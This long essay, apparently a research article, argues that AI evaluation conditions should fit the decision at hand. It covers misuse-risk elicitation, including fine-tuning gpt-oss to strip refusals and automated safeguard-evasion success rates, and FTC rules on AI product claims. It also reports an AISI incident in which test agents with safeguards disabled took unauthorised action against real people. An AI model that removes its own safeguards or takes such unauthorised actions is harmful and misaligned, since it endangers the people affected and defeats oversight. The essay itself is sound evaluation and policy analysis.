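Educational and psychological testers have long debated a similar issue, which is what makes a test valid. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of how we interpret and use a score, not of the test itself. One of his examples is a test of subject knowledge that requires a lot of reading. If we want to know how well people understand the subject, the scores of poor readers will be too low. But the reading belongs in the test if we want to predict performance in a job that requires both subject knowledge and reading.

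A scaffold that discards a model's private reasoning may distort the result for a researcher who wants to know how well the model reasons. But a firm whose own software discards the reasoning in the same way should want the test to discard it too.

Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, recommends writing out each step from the score to the conclusion and checking the assumptions behind it. More ambitious conclusions need more support. Evidence that we have interpreted a score correctly does not by itself justify using the score for a decision. In the invented example, 45% may be an excellent estimate of the success rate with tools. To justify a purchase on that basis, the firm would also need evidence that its staff will use the tools. Shepard (2016) likewise thinks that researchers should organise validation around particular uses.

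In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) apply Kane's approach to machine learning. They divide the reasoning from a benchmark score to a decision into a series of inferences, first to performance on similar data, then to other benchmarks, to the task in general and finally to the decision. Each inference has its own conditions. The last requires a rule for acting on the score that reflects the costs and benefits, treats different groups fairly and avoids harmful side effects. Following Kane, they compare the inferences to the spans of a bridge, which is useless if even one span is bad.

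*Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) takes the same view of safety tests and adds that evidence supporting one use of a result doesn't carry over to its other uses.

Validity theory supports the claim that conditions should depend on the decision, but it doesn't determine which conditions to choose. The five questions are one way to choose them, and they fit some decisions better than others. In a scientific comparison, for instance, there may be no outside user whose behaviour the test should imitate, so researchers have to choose c\* on other grounds, such as whether other laboratories can reproduce it.

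### Convenient conditions

If test conditions depend on the decision, a company may be tempted to choose the conditions that give the number it wants. The vendor in the invented example could describe its customers as experts and advertise 65%, then assume that attackers have no tools and report 30% to a regulator.

The obvious remedy is to fix the conditions before testing and publish them. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the runs begin and reporting each measure separately, not as one combined score. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) argues that evaluators have to fix the materials, questions and scoring for a time so that results are comparable, but should remain willing to re-examine them later. That seems right for misuse in particular, since a new attack method can let attackers create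 conditions they couldn't create when the testers made their plan.

A company that fixes its test conditions in advance can't choose them after seeing the scores, but it can still choose flattering ones at the start, perhaps with the help of private trials. Publishing its answers to the five questions helps more with this problem, because most of them are factual claims that outsiders can dispute. Usage records would show whether 5% or 50% of customers use an expert scaffold, and security researchers have views about what attackers can afford. If the company also publishes the rate for each set of conditions, readers who reject its weights can substitute their own.

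Even if every decision had to use the same test conditions, somebody would still have to choose them, and whatever they chose would be wrong for many of the decisions.

### Capability as one underlying quantity

A deeper objection is that a capability is a single property of a model, which tests measure well or badly. The four rates in the invented example would then be four imperfect measurements of that property. *The concept of validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defends a theory of this kind, in which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. Under this theory, a test's validity doesn't depend on how anyone plans to use the scores.

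Suppose they are right, and that each model has a capability θ for finding security flaws. A simple version, similar to models that educational testers use, is

log[p(c) / (1 − p(c))] = θ − d(c),

where d(c) is how difficult conditions c make the task. Fine-tuning changes the model and so might change θ, so we can leave it aside. Now take a second model whose θ is higher by 1. Its success rates would be 54% in default chat, 69% with tools and 83% with the expert scaffold.

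A quantity like this would be very useful because it would rank the two models in the same order under all conditions and let us predict the second model's rates without testing it in each one. But the second model would still have an average of 59% for the firm and a maximum of 83% for the attacker. We could not tell from θ which of these to use, because that depends on what the firm's staff and the attackers will do, not on the model.

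One number is also probably not enough. If it were, a better model would be better at every task that draws on the capability. Opus 5 did somewhat better than GPT-5.4 on the retail tasks and much worse on the travel tasks, so a single capability for "business tasks" doesn't fit the data. We could assume a separate capability for each kind of task, but each one would predict less as we added more.

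Attempts to measure a model's underlying capability tend to produce another score that depends on the test conditions. In *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026) broke visual problems into steps and tested models that accept both images and text. On the steps that required reasoning, the models scored 0.41 when they worked out the earlier steps themselves and 0.72 when the testers supplied the correct answers to those steps. The researchers call the higher figure "intrinsic capability". A developer can compare the two scores and see that mistakes in earlier steps cause much of the failure on reasoning steps. A customer who has no correct answers to supply should expect a score closer to 0.41.

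Freiesleben and Zezulka see the two theories of validity as complementary, with one describing what a test measures and the other what we can infer from it. We can therefore accept that a model has real underlying capabilities and still choose the test conditions to suit the decision.

### Using a result for a different decision

Testing is expensive, so people will often want to reuse a result that someone else gathered for another purpose. This may be easy if the testers published the success rate for each set of conditions. A second firm whose staff always use tools can read off 45%, if its tasks and standard of success are similar.

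A published maximum or average still limits what the other can be. An average can't exceed the maximum, so if a thorough misuse test finds a maximum of 65%, no firm restricted to the same conditions will average more than that. Likewise, if a product test finds an average of 35.5%, an attacker with access to the product can reach at least 35.5%. A low maximum is therefore informative for buyers, and a high average is informative for security officials. Officials learn almost nothing from a low average, because a rare but dangerous set of conditions may contribute very little to it.

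If an attacker can reproduce the one set of conditions used in a test, the result is a minimum for what the attacker can achieve with the model. It may be a poor guide to the model's average score across the firm's use. If the firm knows only that the model scores 45% with tools, and that tools account for 25% of use, the average could be anywhere between about 11% and 86%. If the firm also knows that the model scores 30% in default chat, which accounts for another 70% of use, the range narrows to between about 32% and 37%.

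Rankings may transfer better than scores. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss ImageNet, a large test of image classification that researchers later recreated with new pictures. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new version, but their order stayed the same. Someone could therefore have relied on the old test to choose between two models, but not to estimate their error rates on new pictures. The order is not always this stable, and in the hotel chain's case it would change. A ranking is also little help to an official deciding whether even the weakest model on the list is too dangerous to release.

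## Misuse risk: what an attacker could get from the model

A misuse assessment estimates the most an attacker could get from a model, so testers have to try harder than an ordinary user would. If a company publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, anyone who has them can train the model further. Even if the weights stay secure, the users of a popular model will together try far more approaches than any test team, and some will tell others what worked.

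A model may refuse a task it can do, so a low score can reflect refusal rather than inability. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, scored about 0% on one set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. Human experts scored about 20%. OpenAI then trained a copy of the model further, partly to stop the refusals and partly to make it better at biology, and the copy scored higher than the experts.

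### What the attacker has access to

Someone using a chatbot on a website can change little except the prompts. A programming interface, through which other software sends requests to the model, also lets an attacker build a scaffold, add tools and automate thousands of attempts. But the company's filters stay in place, and its staff can close the account. Someone who has the weights can run the model without any outside filter, train it further and keep using it for as long as they can pay for the computing.

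| Access | What the attacker can change | Conditions to test |
|---|---|---|
| Product | prompts and the product's own settings | safeguards on, with persistent attempts to get round them |
| Programming interface | also the scaffold, tools and number of attempts | the same, plus a strong scaffold and a large computing budget |
| Weights | also the safeguards and the weights themselves | safeguards off, with fine-tuning and no limits set by a host |

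Some arrangements fall between these levels. Several companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an API. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that this can override the model's safeguards, so tests of such an API should include fine-tuning. Other companies vary the safeguards by customer. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. An attacker who got through the vetting for Mythos would face weaker safeguards than the general public does.

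*FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, defines its attacker unusually clearly as someone with general scientific literacy and repeated access to a commercial API, but no expertise in the relevant field and no laboratory. A low score under those assumptions could reassure a company that hosts its model. It would be little help in deciding whether to publish the weights, because a trained biologist could then download and modify them.

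### Skill and budget

Two attackers with the same access may differ greatly in what they can do with it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels. Money ranges from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months.

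These levels allow 12,500 combinations, so testers can try only a few. Keeping the attributes separate is useful because many attackers are strong in some and weak in others. Zhang's example is a small extremist group with little money or equipment but good knowledge of the field and plenty of time.

Testers can also use the attacker's attributes to set test conditions. Skill with AI determines whether testers should build a scaffold or fine-tune the model, and money and time limit the number of attempts.

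Most developers describe the attacker much more vaguely. Zhang collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies. One of the most specific came from the start-up Magic, which imagined an attacker as talented as a computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million of computing. Other policies refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" attackers without defining the terms, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia don't describe an attacker.

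Microsoft's policy commits it to extrapolating its elicitation effort to the resources of relevant attackers (the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a similar duty). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores a commitment worded this way at 75%, partly because the policy doesn't specify what those resources are. Without that information, outsiders can't check whether the testers put in enough effort.

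Testers may also impose limits that no attacker would face. CTI-REALM, a cybersecurity benchmark, normally limits the number of messages in each task. A model that reaches the limit scores zero, even on parts of the task it has already completed. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) reports results for 26 models run without an effective limit. The two best open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download) matched or beat the two strongest closed models in the comparison, and one did so at less than a tenth of their cost. Attackers running a private copy of a model can let it continue for as long as they can pay for it, so the results without the limit are the better guide to misuse risk.

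### METR's elicitation guidelines

Much of today's practice goes back to guidelines that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published in 2024. They were meant to help testers estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without doing all of that work themselves. METR hoped a small, experienced team could finish the evaluation within a month.

The testers start with basic elicitation. They fine-tune the model to follow instructions and use tools, and they give it a scaffold that lets it reason step by step, run commands and manage long tasks. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use whichever performs best. METR also recommended a computing budget of at least twice what a person would be paid to do the task. The testers make their improvements on practice tasks and keep other tasks for the final test.

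They then read the records of failed runs and sort the failures into three kinds. A spurious failure has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. A real failure has no obvious fix. A trade-off has an easy fix for the task in question, but the fix might make the model worse at other tasks.

| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | the model refuses, or a bug cuts off its instructions | fix it and continue or rerun, or count the run as a success |
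| Real | the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | leave it as a failure, after trying to fix such failures on the practice tasks |
| Trade-off | the model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of budget | treat it as spurious, or fix the main types on the practice tasks and leave the rest |

The score can change a lot depending on how testers treat failures. Suppose a model succeeds on 40 of 100 tasks, refuses 25, fails 10 because of bugs and five because of trade-offs, and has 20 real failures. Its raw score is 40%. Counting the 35 refusals and bug failures as successes raises the score to 75%. Discarding them, as Harding and Sharadin's protocol does with refusals, gives 62%. Counting a refusal as a success is more cautious because it assumes the model could have done the task, when it might have failed. Fixing the problem and rerunning the task takes longer, but it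 lets testers measure the result instead of guessing.

METR described its recommendations as informed guesses. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and it had no experimental evidence that the three kinds of failure were distinct or responded to further work as expected. As a check, it suggested having a second team try to improve substantially on the first team's score.

No single procedure has replaced the guidelines. METR (2025) has since announced assessments of whole companies, but these cover the risk that people lose control of AI systems rather than misuse. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) found no standard procedure for testing what an open-weight model could do after an attacker modifies it.

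### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Before publishing the weights of gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out what a capable attacker could do with them. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who understood machine learning, could collect specialist training data and could spend at least a million dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They studied the larger of the two gpt-oss models, varying whether it refused requests, whether it had further training in biology or cybersecurity, which tools it could use and how many attempts it had.

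The team compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with o3, one of OpenAI's closed models. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help creating known biological threats. If fine-tuned gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it was probably below that level too.

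In biology, further training raised some scores substantially. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the others. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 and beat DeepSeek R1 with web browsing by 3 to 5 points. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

In cybersecurity, further training made little difference. No additional elicitation method added more than four points, and gpt-oss remained below o3. None of the models completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

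OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available from open-weight models, but would not advance them much. This conclusion contributed to its decision to publish the weights. Its comparison with rival open-weight models may well have overstated the difference, because OpenAI didn't give them the same further training as gpt-oss.

The study also provides some evidence about whether the failures METR classed as spurious are easy to fix. OpenAI reduced refusals, which METR had put in this category, almost to zero while maintaining the model's general performance. Many of the cybersecurity failures involved giving up early, mishandling time limits or getting the format of a command wrong, and METR's list of spurious failures includes similar problems. If these had been easy to fix, we might expect the further training to have helped more.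 However, OpenAI did not target each problem separately, so this is only weak evidence that METR was too optimistic about fixing them.

Comparing a model with existing ones measures marginal risk, the risk that its release adds to what is already available. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each one adds little. If developers accepted a two-point improvement on the best available model, ten releases could add 20 points without any failing the test. Developers therefore also need a limit on absolute risk.

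### Could someone else do better?

Strictly speaking, testing deliberately modified models gives a lower bound on what attackers could extract, not an upper bound as Tse and colleagues suggest. The testers have tried only some of the conditions an attacker could use.

To use the result as an upper bound, we also have to assume that no attacker would do better than the testers. OpenAI had some grounds for assuming this, since it used its most effective training methods and some of the data took more expertise to assemble than a novice would have. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their scaffolds were simple, so a determined group might improve on both.

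More attempts could help an attacker too. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level hacking competition problems. They thought this many attempts might be feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

Attackers also have more time than testers. Testers can add a safety margin for future improvements, but they have little evidence about how large it should be.

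The best evidence that a laboratory has done enough would be that other skilled teams tried to improve on its result and failed. A staged release lets those teams try while the company can still change its plans. Z.AI, which helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, arranged for vetted security partners to evaluate its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings before it published the weights. Published tests of this kind are rare. When Casper and colleagues surveyed the field, gpt-oss was the only leading open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported tests of adversarial fine-tuning before release.

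### Results with and without safeguards

Developers often release a model with a system card, a report on the model's capabilities and risks. According to CyberScoop, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model, reports that the model reproduced nearly 80% of a set of known vulnerabilities in open-source software from general descriptions when it had no safeguards, and 1% with safeguards.

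The 80% figure is the better guide to what a thief could do with stolen weights. The 1% figure is the better guide to what customers can do, provided the safeguards work as well against people trying to get around them as they did in the test.

Safeguards may not hold when someone tries to evade them. SC Media reports that the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 blocked every offensive cybersecurity task in tests where nobody tried to get past them. When Anthropic automated the attempts to evade them, 5.4% succeeded, compared with 56.6% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic described most of these tasks as simple and unrepresentative, and said it had not yet seen an attempt succeed on more complex, realistic ones. The 56.6% and the 1% come from different tasks, so we can't compare them directly. But the difference is large enough to be a good reason to ask how hard the testers tried to evade the safeguards before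 relying on a figure measured with safeguards in place.

We also need to know when the evaluators ran the test. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August 2026 so that it would block fewer legitimate requests. Anthropic kept the restrictions on work such as virology and toxicology. A biology result "with safeguards" from July might have been out of date within weeks, even though the model's weights hadn't changed.

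Safeguards can also affect harmless tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) notes that Fable scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Fable's safeguards send some requests to a different model, so its score partly reflects that model's performance.

Testing without safeguards has risks of its own. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models for misuse with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team detected unusual data transfers during a cybersecurity test in July 2026, and the institute found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action directed at real people and organisations. Testers who remove a model's safeguards therefore need to contain it more carefully.

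### Strong attackers and weak ones

Assuming the strongest possible attacker may seem like the safe choice, but it can overstate how much risk a model adds. In an invented example, a state laboratory would succeed at a dangerous project 80% of the time without the model and 85% with it, while a group of novices would go from 2% to 30%. The laboratory has the higher success rate, but the model makes much more difference to the novices. (Trials that compare people working with and without a model try to measure this difference directly.)

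Google DeepMind applies similar reasoning to theft in its safety policy, which Zhang quotes. It argues that the attackers a model would help most with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons have low to medium resources, so they are unlikely to be capable of a sophisticated theft of its weights. If so, testing what a state could do with stolen weights would reveal little about the attackers who would benefit most from the model. The argument doesn't apply to published weights, because attackers don't need to steal them.

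Assuming a weak attacker, by contrast, understates the risk, because methods spread. Tse and colleagues divide attackers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced organisations, and argue that the interaction between these groups matters more than any one of them. For example, a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the altered copy, which ordinary users can then download even if they couldn't have made it themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes many open-weight models that people have fine-tuned to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards.

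It is less clear how far this applies to the largest models. Tse and colleagues note that running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced attackers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users will also lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though highly motivated attackers remain a concern.

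Keeping a model closed may delay its misuse by only a few months. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models from the first nine months of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A novice stopped by a filter today may be able to download a comparable model without the filter in about half a year.

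We can accept both the arguments against assuming a strong attacker and those against assuming a weak one, because they mostly concern different attributes. Improvements to a model spread easily, because one team can do the work and thousands of people can copy the result. Laboratories and practical experience are much harder to copy. For published weights, it therefore seems reasonable to assume strong elicitation and then ask what a weak user could do with the improved model. OpenAI's study partly followed this approach, since specialists did the fine-tuning and the "High" level in biology concerned help to novices. However, it tested the model's answers, not what novices could do with them.

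For a hosted model, the right assumption depends partly on how quickly the company notices misuse and blocks the method.

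## Product claims: what ordinary users get

Someone buying an AI product wants to know how it performs by default, not the most a skilled attacker could get from the model. If a company advertises that its system can do a task, a buyer can reasonably infer that the product, as sold, does the task most of the time on material like the buyer's. The company may mean other conditions, such as a special scaffold or the best of several attempts, but a buyer can't tell that from the word "can".

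### How US law reads an advertisement

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, an advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choice, even if the seller didn't intend to mislead them. If reasonable consumers could take a claim in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

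When a speaker and a listener assume different facts in interpreting a "can" claim, advertising law largely goes by the listener's interpretation. The FTC considers how a reasonable member of the target audience would understand the claim. Machine learning engineers may read "98% accurate" as a score on a particular benchmark, while teachers would probably expect the product to be right about 98 of every 100 essays they give it. A correction in fine print is usually not enough to fix a misleading headline.

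The seller also needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it, so a good test result that arrives after the advertisement is too late. The amount of evidence needed depends partly on the harm a false claim would do and the cost of getting the evidence. A company that advertises "tests show" must have at least the tests it refers to.

Under the FTC's Endorsement Guides, a testimonial about one customer's results probably implies that customers generally get similar results. If the company can't show that those results are typical, it should clearly state what buyers can generally expect. Since the FTC revised the guides in 2009, adding "results not typical" has usually not been enough.

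Launch announcements for AI models contain many testimonials. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, from July 2026, quotes a customer who says Opus 5 "hit 100%" on a customer-retention task that earlier models had failed. The task ran from a raw workbook to alerts and a summary. The same customer mentions AutomationBench, which tests whether models can complete business tasks from start to finish. Opus 5 passed 26.9% of it, according to a table OpenAI published in September. The testimonial may be accurate, but a buyer with a different business task should give more weight to the AutomationBench result.

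### Workado's 98%

Workado sold an AI Content Detector to consumers who wanted to know whether a person or a program such as ChatGPT had written a text. It advertised the detector as 98% accurate and claimed to have developed it using many kinds of writing, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, so that ordinary users would get better results.

In April 2025, the FTC alleged that the detector's underlying model was trained or fine-tuned to classify only academic text effectively. Independent testing had found that it was 53% accurate on general text. A customer who believed the advertisement would expect two mistakes in 100 ordinary documents, but the detector would make about 47.

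The difference matters even more to someone who has to act on a result. Suppose a program wrote 10% of the articles an editor receives, and the detector is equally accurate on human and machine text. With 98% accuracy, about 84% of the articles it flagged would be machine-written. With 53% accuracy, the figure would be 11%, barely higher than the 10% among all the articles the editor receives.

Even a 98% score on academic essays would not have supported the advertisement, because Workado was selling the detector for general writing. If Workado had advertised it only to universities and only for academic essays, the 53% figure would have been largely irrelevant.

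Workado settled, so no court ruled on the allegations. The FTC approved the final order 3–0 later in 2025. Workado may make claims about the effectiveness of any AI content detection product only if they are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. It must keep that evidence, email eligible customers about the settlement, and send the FTC a compliance report one year after the order and in each of the next three years. According to Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), a law firm's commentary on the proposed order, Workado did not have to pay anything, although each future violation could cost it up to $53,088.

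It is less clear what evidence would satisfy the FTC in another case. Crowell & Moring thought the standards for AI performance claims were still developing but would probably require information about both testing and training. A seller could reasonably conclude that it should at least test its product on the kind of material its customers have.

Claims without a number can also be deceptive. DoNotPay advertised its "AI Lawyer" service as the world's first robot lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's output matched a human lawyer's. In February 2025, the FTC finalised an order requiring the company to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that the service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

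The US advertising industry also has a self-regulatory body, the National Advertising Division, which reviewed Microsoft's claims for its Copilot assistant in June 2025. Microsoft had advertised that between 67% and 75% of users said they were more productive, depending on how long they had used it. The division found that the underlying study showed how productive people felt, which was not good evidence that they were more productive. It recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or explain what it was based on. (Finding out how much people achieve with a model takes a different kind of study.)

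### Scores in a launch announcement

AI companies announce most new models with a table of benchmark scores and put many of the test conditions in footnotes. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra, which GPT-6.2 Astra has since succeeded, is a fairly candid example:

| Published result | Conditions | What a customer should know |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 | OpenAI's own scaffold; best score at any reasoning setting | a customer's software may discard the reasoning that this scaffold keeps |
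| 88.0% on SRE-Bench, a test of reverse engineering | one attempt per task | the score rises to 99.2% with four attempts, which helps only if the customer can recognise a success |
| 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use | tasks that work offline; partial credit | the share of tasks it fully completed can't be higher than 72.6%, and is probably lower |
| 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks | no production safeguards | the version on sale at launch refused to create such attacks |

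The ExploitBench row has the largest gap. OpenAI put the 100% score in its opening paragraph and explained further down that the product would refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks, including writing exploits to demonstrate a flaw. OpenAI planned to loosen the restrictions for some defenders in the following weeks. The score is useful to someone assessing misuse, but a security firm that bought the model on launch day to write exploits would have got almost no use from it.

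Reporting a model's best score at any reasoning setting can mislead customers, because that setting may be slower or more expensive than the one they use. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Anthropic's model first on its intelligence index, with a score of 65. At the maximum setting used for that score, each task took 44 minutes and cost $26.54 on average, the highest cost among the 73 models compared. A customer who needs an answer within five minutes can't rely on that score.

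The second problem is statistical, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Suppose a model performs equally well at six settings, but each measured score has a chance error with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of the six will be about 2.5 points too high on average. That could change which of two close rivals appears to be ahead, but it can't explain a gap of 20 points.

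Test conditions also include the instructions given to the model. For FrontierCode, a coding test, OpenAI told Astra to avoid unnecessary test files and to write clean code that a project could accept. The wording resembled instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and OpenAI had not tuned it for the test. The result is therefore a reasonable guide for Codex customers, but a firm that uses Astra through the API with its own instructions may get different results.

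Test conditions can also make a product look worse than it is. OpenAI tested how often its models caused unintended harm on computer tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. Without the protections it normally gives users of Codex and ChatGPT Work, the rate was 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. With one of those protections, an automatic review of the model's actions, the rates were 4.3% and 1.8%. For a customer whose product already had the automatic review, switching from Sol to Astra would lower the rate on these tasks by 2.5 percentage points, compared with 19.6 points without the protections.

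Anthropic reported some of its test conditions more usefully in the Opus 5 announcement. Its charts show performance and cost at each reasoning setting, so customers can look up the setting they would pay for. For Frontier-Bench, a coding test, it gave the average of five attempts per task and named the scaffold, mini-SWE-agent. Anthropic's own coding product, Claude Code, uses a different scaffold, so its users still have to assume that the result carries over.

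### When the tested version is not the one on sale

An early dispute over this issue concerned Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights Meta published in April 2025. Meta advertised the model's high ranking on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The version that ranked second was an experimental one that Meta had adapted for conversation and had not released. Meta's announcement mentioned an "experimental chat version", but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model. When LMArena later added the version people could download, it ranked about 32nd.

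A buyer who noticed the word "experimental" still couldn't have known how differently the two versions performed. Reporting a score for the version on sale is much more useful than disclosing that the two versions differ.

The same product name can cover several versions at once. OpenAI says in a footnote that GPT-5.6 Sol in ordinary ChatGPT conversations differs slightly from the version in its API and Codex. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, filters checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the requests that the filters flagged.

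Anthropic reported that the filters passed requests to the older Opus 4.8 in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that in the rest Fable 5 performed effectively as well as the restricted version, Mythos 5. A score measured without the filters would therefore have been a good guide for most customers, but not for biologists, because Opus 4.8 answered most requests about biology. If biologists account for 2% of sessions and nearly all of theirs go to the older model, the overall rate can still be below 5%, so biologists can't use it to estimate how often they will get the older model.

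The switching also made it hard for outsiders to check Anthropic's results. Anthropic said it would tell users whenever the older model answered, but *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model they were getting. The switching rate on one benchmark, ProgramBench, was 100%, so a tester who attributed the result to Fable 5 would have been reporting on another model.

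Testers differ in how they treat answers from a substitute model. On Frontier-Bench, Anthropic let Opus 4.8 answer when the filters stopped Opus 5 or Fable 5. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's remark that Claude Fable 5.2's leaderboard results on another test, Agents' Last Exam, leave out nine tasks that a substitute model answered. Results that include the substitute's answers are more useful to a buyer, because customers will get those answers too, while results that leave them out make more sense for studying Fable 5.2 itself.

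### Correct once and correct every time

A product can be accurate on average and still fail in ways that surprise its users. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four close variants. The study measured how often a model was right on a single try, and in how many families it was right consistently across repeated tries and variants.

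The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try. When the test required consistency, they averaged 85.8%, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. About one answer in 30 was wrong, but about one family of questions in seven contained an error. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the test, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with text.

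Other models were far less consistent. In a group of 12 that included both leading models and faster, lighter ones, every model scored at least 98.5% when it had several chances to find the right answer, but their consistency scores ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A seller who reported only the score with several chances could make the best and worst of these products look almost the same.

The wording of a question can have a similar effect. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, a paper from October 2026, compares models' answers to several phrasings of the same question. It calls a question reliable if the model gets every phrasing right, brittle if it gets some right, and absent if it gets none right. Suppose two products both score 70%. One answers the same 70% of questions correctly however the customer phrases them, and the other answers every question correctly in 70% of phrasings. Customers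 could learn what to use the first product for, but they wouldn't know whether any particular answer from the second was correct.

These results make a short trial a weak test of a product. Suppose a product is dependable on 86% of the kinds of task a firm has, and the firm tries three kinds at random. The chance that the product is dependable on all three is 64% (0.86³). Even if it is not dependable on one of them, it may happen to succeed at that task during the trial.

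The single-try score and the consistent score support different product claims. The single-try score is enough for "answers 97% of these questions correctly". But "can count the objects in your photos" suggests that a customer who has seen the product work can expect it to work on the next similar photo, so the seller should have evidence of consistency. If customers ask occasional questions and look at the answers, it seems fair for a seller to defend the second claim by saying that nobody expects perfection and 97% is already "most of the time". That defence is much weaker if the seller recommends the product for automated work that nobody checks, which is also where Kelly and colleagues think consistency matters most.

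The 85.8% doesn't estimate how dependable these models are in ordinary use. The researchers kept a question as the starting point for a family only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it at least once in four tries and a person would find failing it absurd. Everyday requests aren't selected this way, so models may well be more consistent on them. The test also leaves out tools and scaffolds, which could prevent some errors and introduce others. A seller that wants to claim consistency would need to repeat the test on its own customers' tasks.

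### No typical user, and no fixed product

Sellers can reply that a general chatbot has no typical user, since a lawyer, a programmer and a child doing homework bring it different tasks and have different skills. The company may also change the product's instructions, filters or default reasoning setting from one week to the next, so a careful measurement could be out of date before anyone reads it.

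The first part of the reply is true, but it is a better argument against making broad claims than against providing evidence. A company can average over its users or report separate results for the main groups, and it has usage records that its customers lack. Anthropic's figure for how often its filters intervened shows that companies can measure ordinary use quickly when they want to. If no average would be meaningful to most buyers, the company can advertise performance on particular tasks instead. Sellers also appeal to typical users when it helps them sell. Workado, for example, told customers that its training material made the detector more accurate for "the average user".

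Frequent changes to the product are a more serious difficulty. In July 2026, about seven weeks after launching Fable 5, Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8 with the newer Opus 5 as the model that answered biology requests blocked by Fable 5's filters. In August, it loosened the biology filters. A biologist's results could have changed twice that summer, so a June score could not have described the product throughout.

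But the company chooses when to make these changes, and it can rerun a small test each time. At the $26.54 per task that Artificial Analysis paid on average for Claude Fable 5.2, 100 tasks with five attempts each would cost about $13,000 at list prices. That is a small sum for a large laboratory, and most products and settings cost much less. The company could then put a date and version on each claim, and withdraw the claim if the result fell. This would also fit the legal rule that a seller needs evidence when it makes a claim, because the seller keeps making the claim for as long as the advertisement stays on a website.

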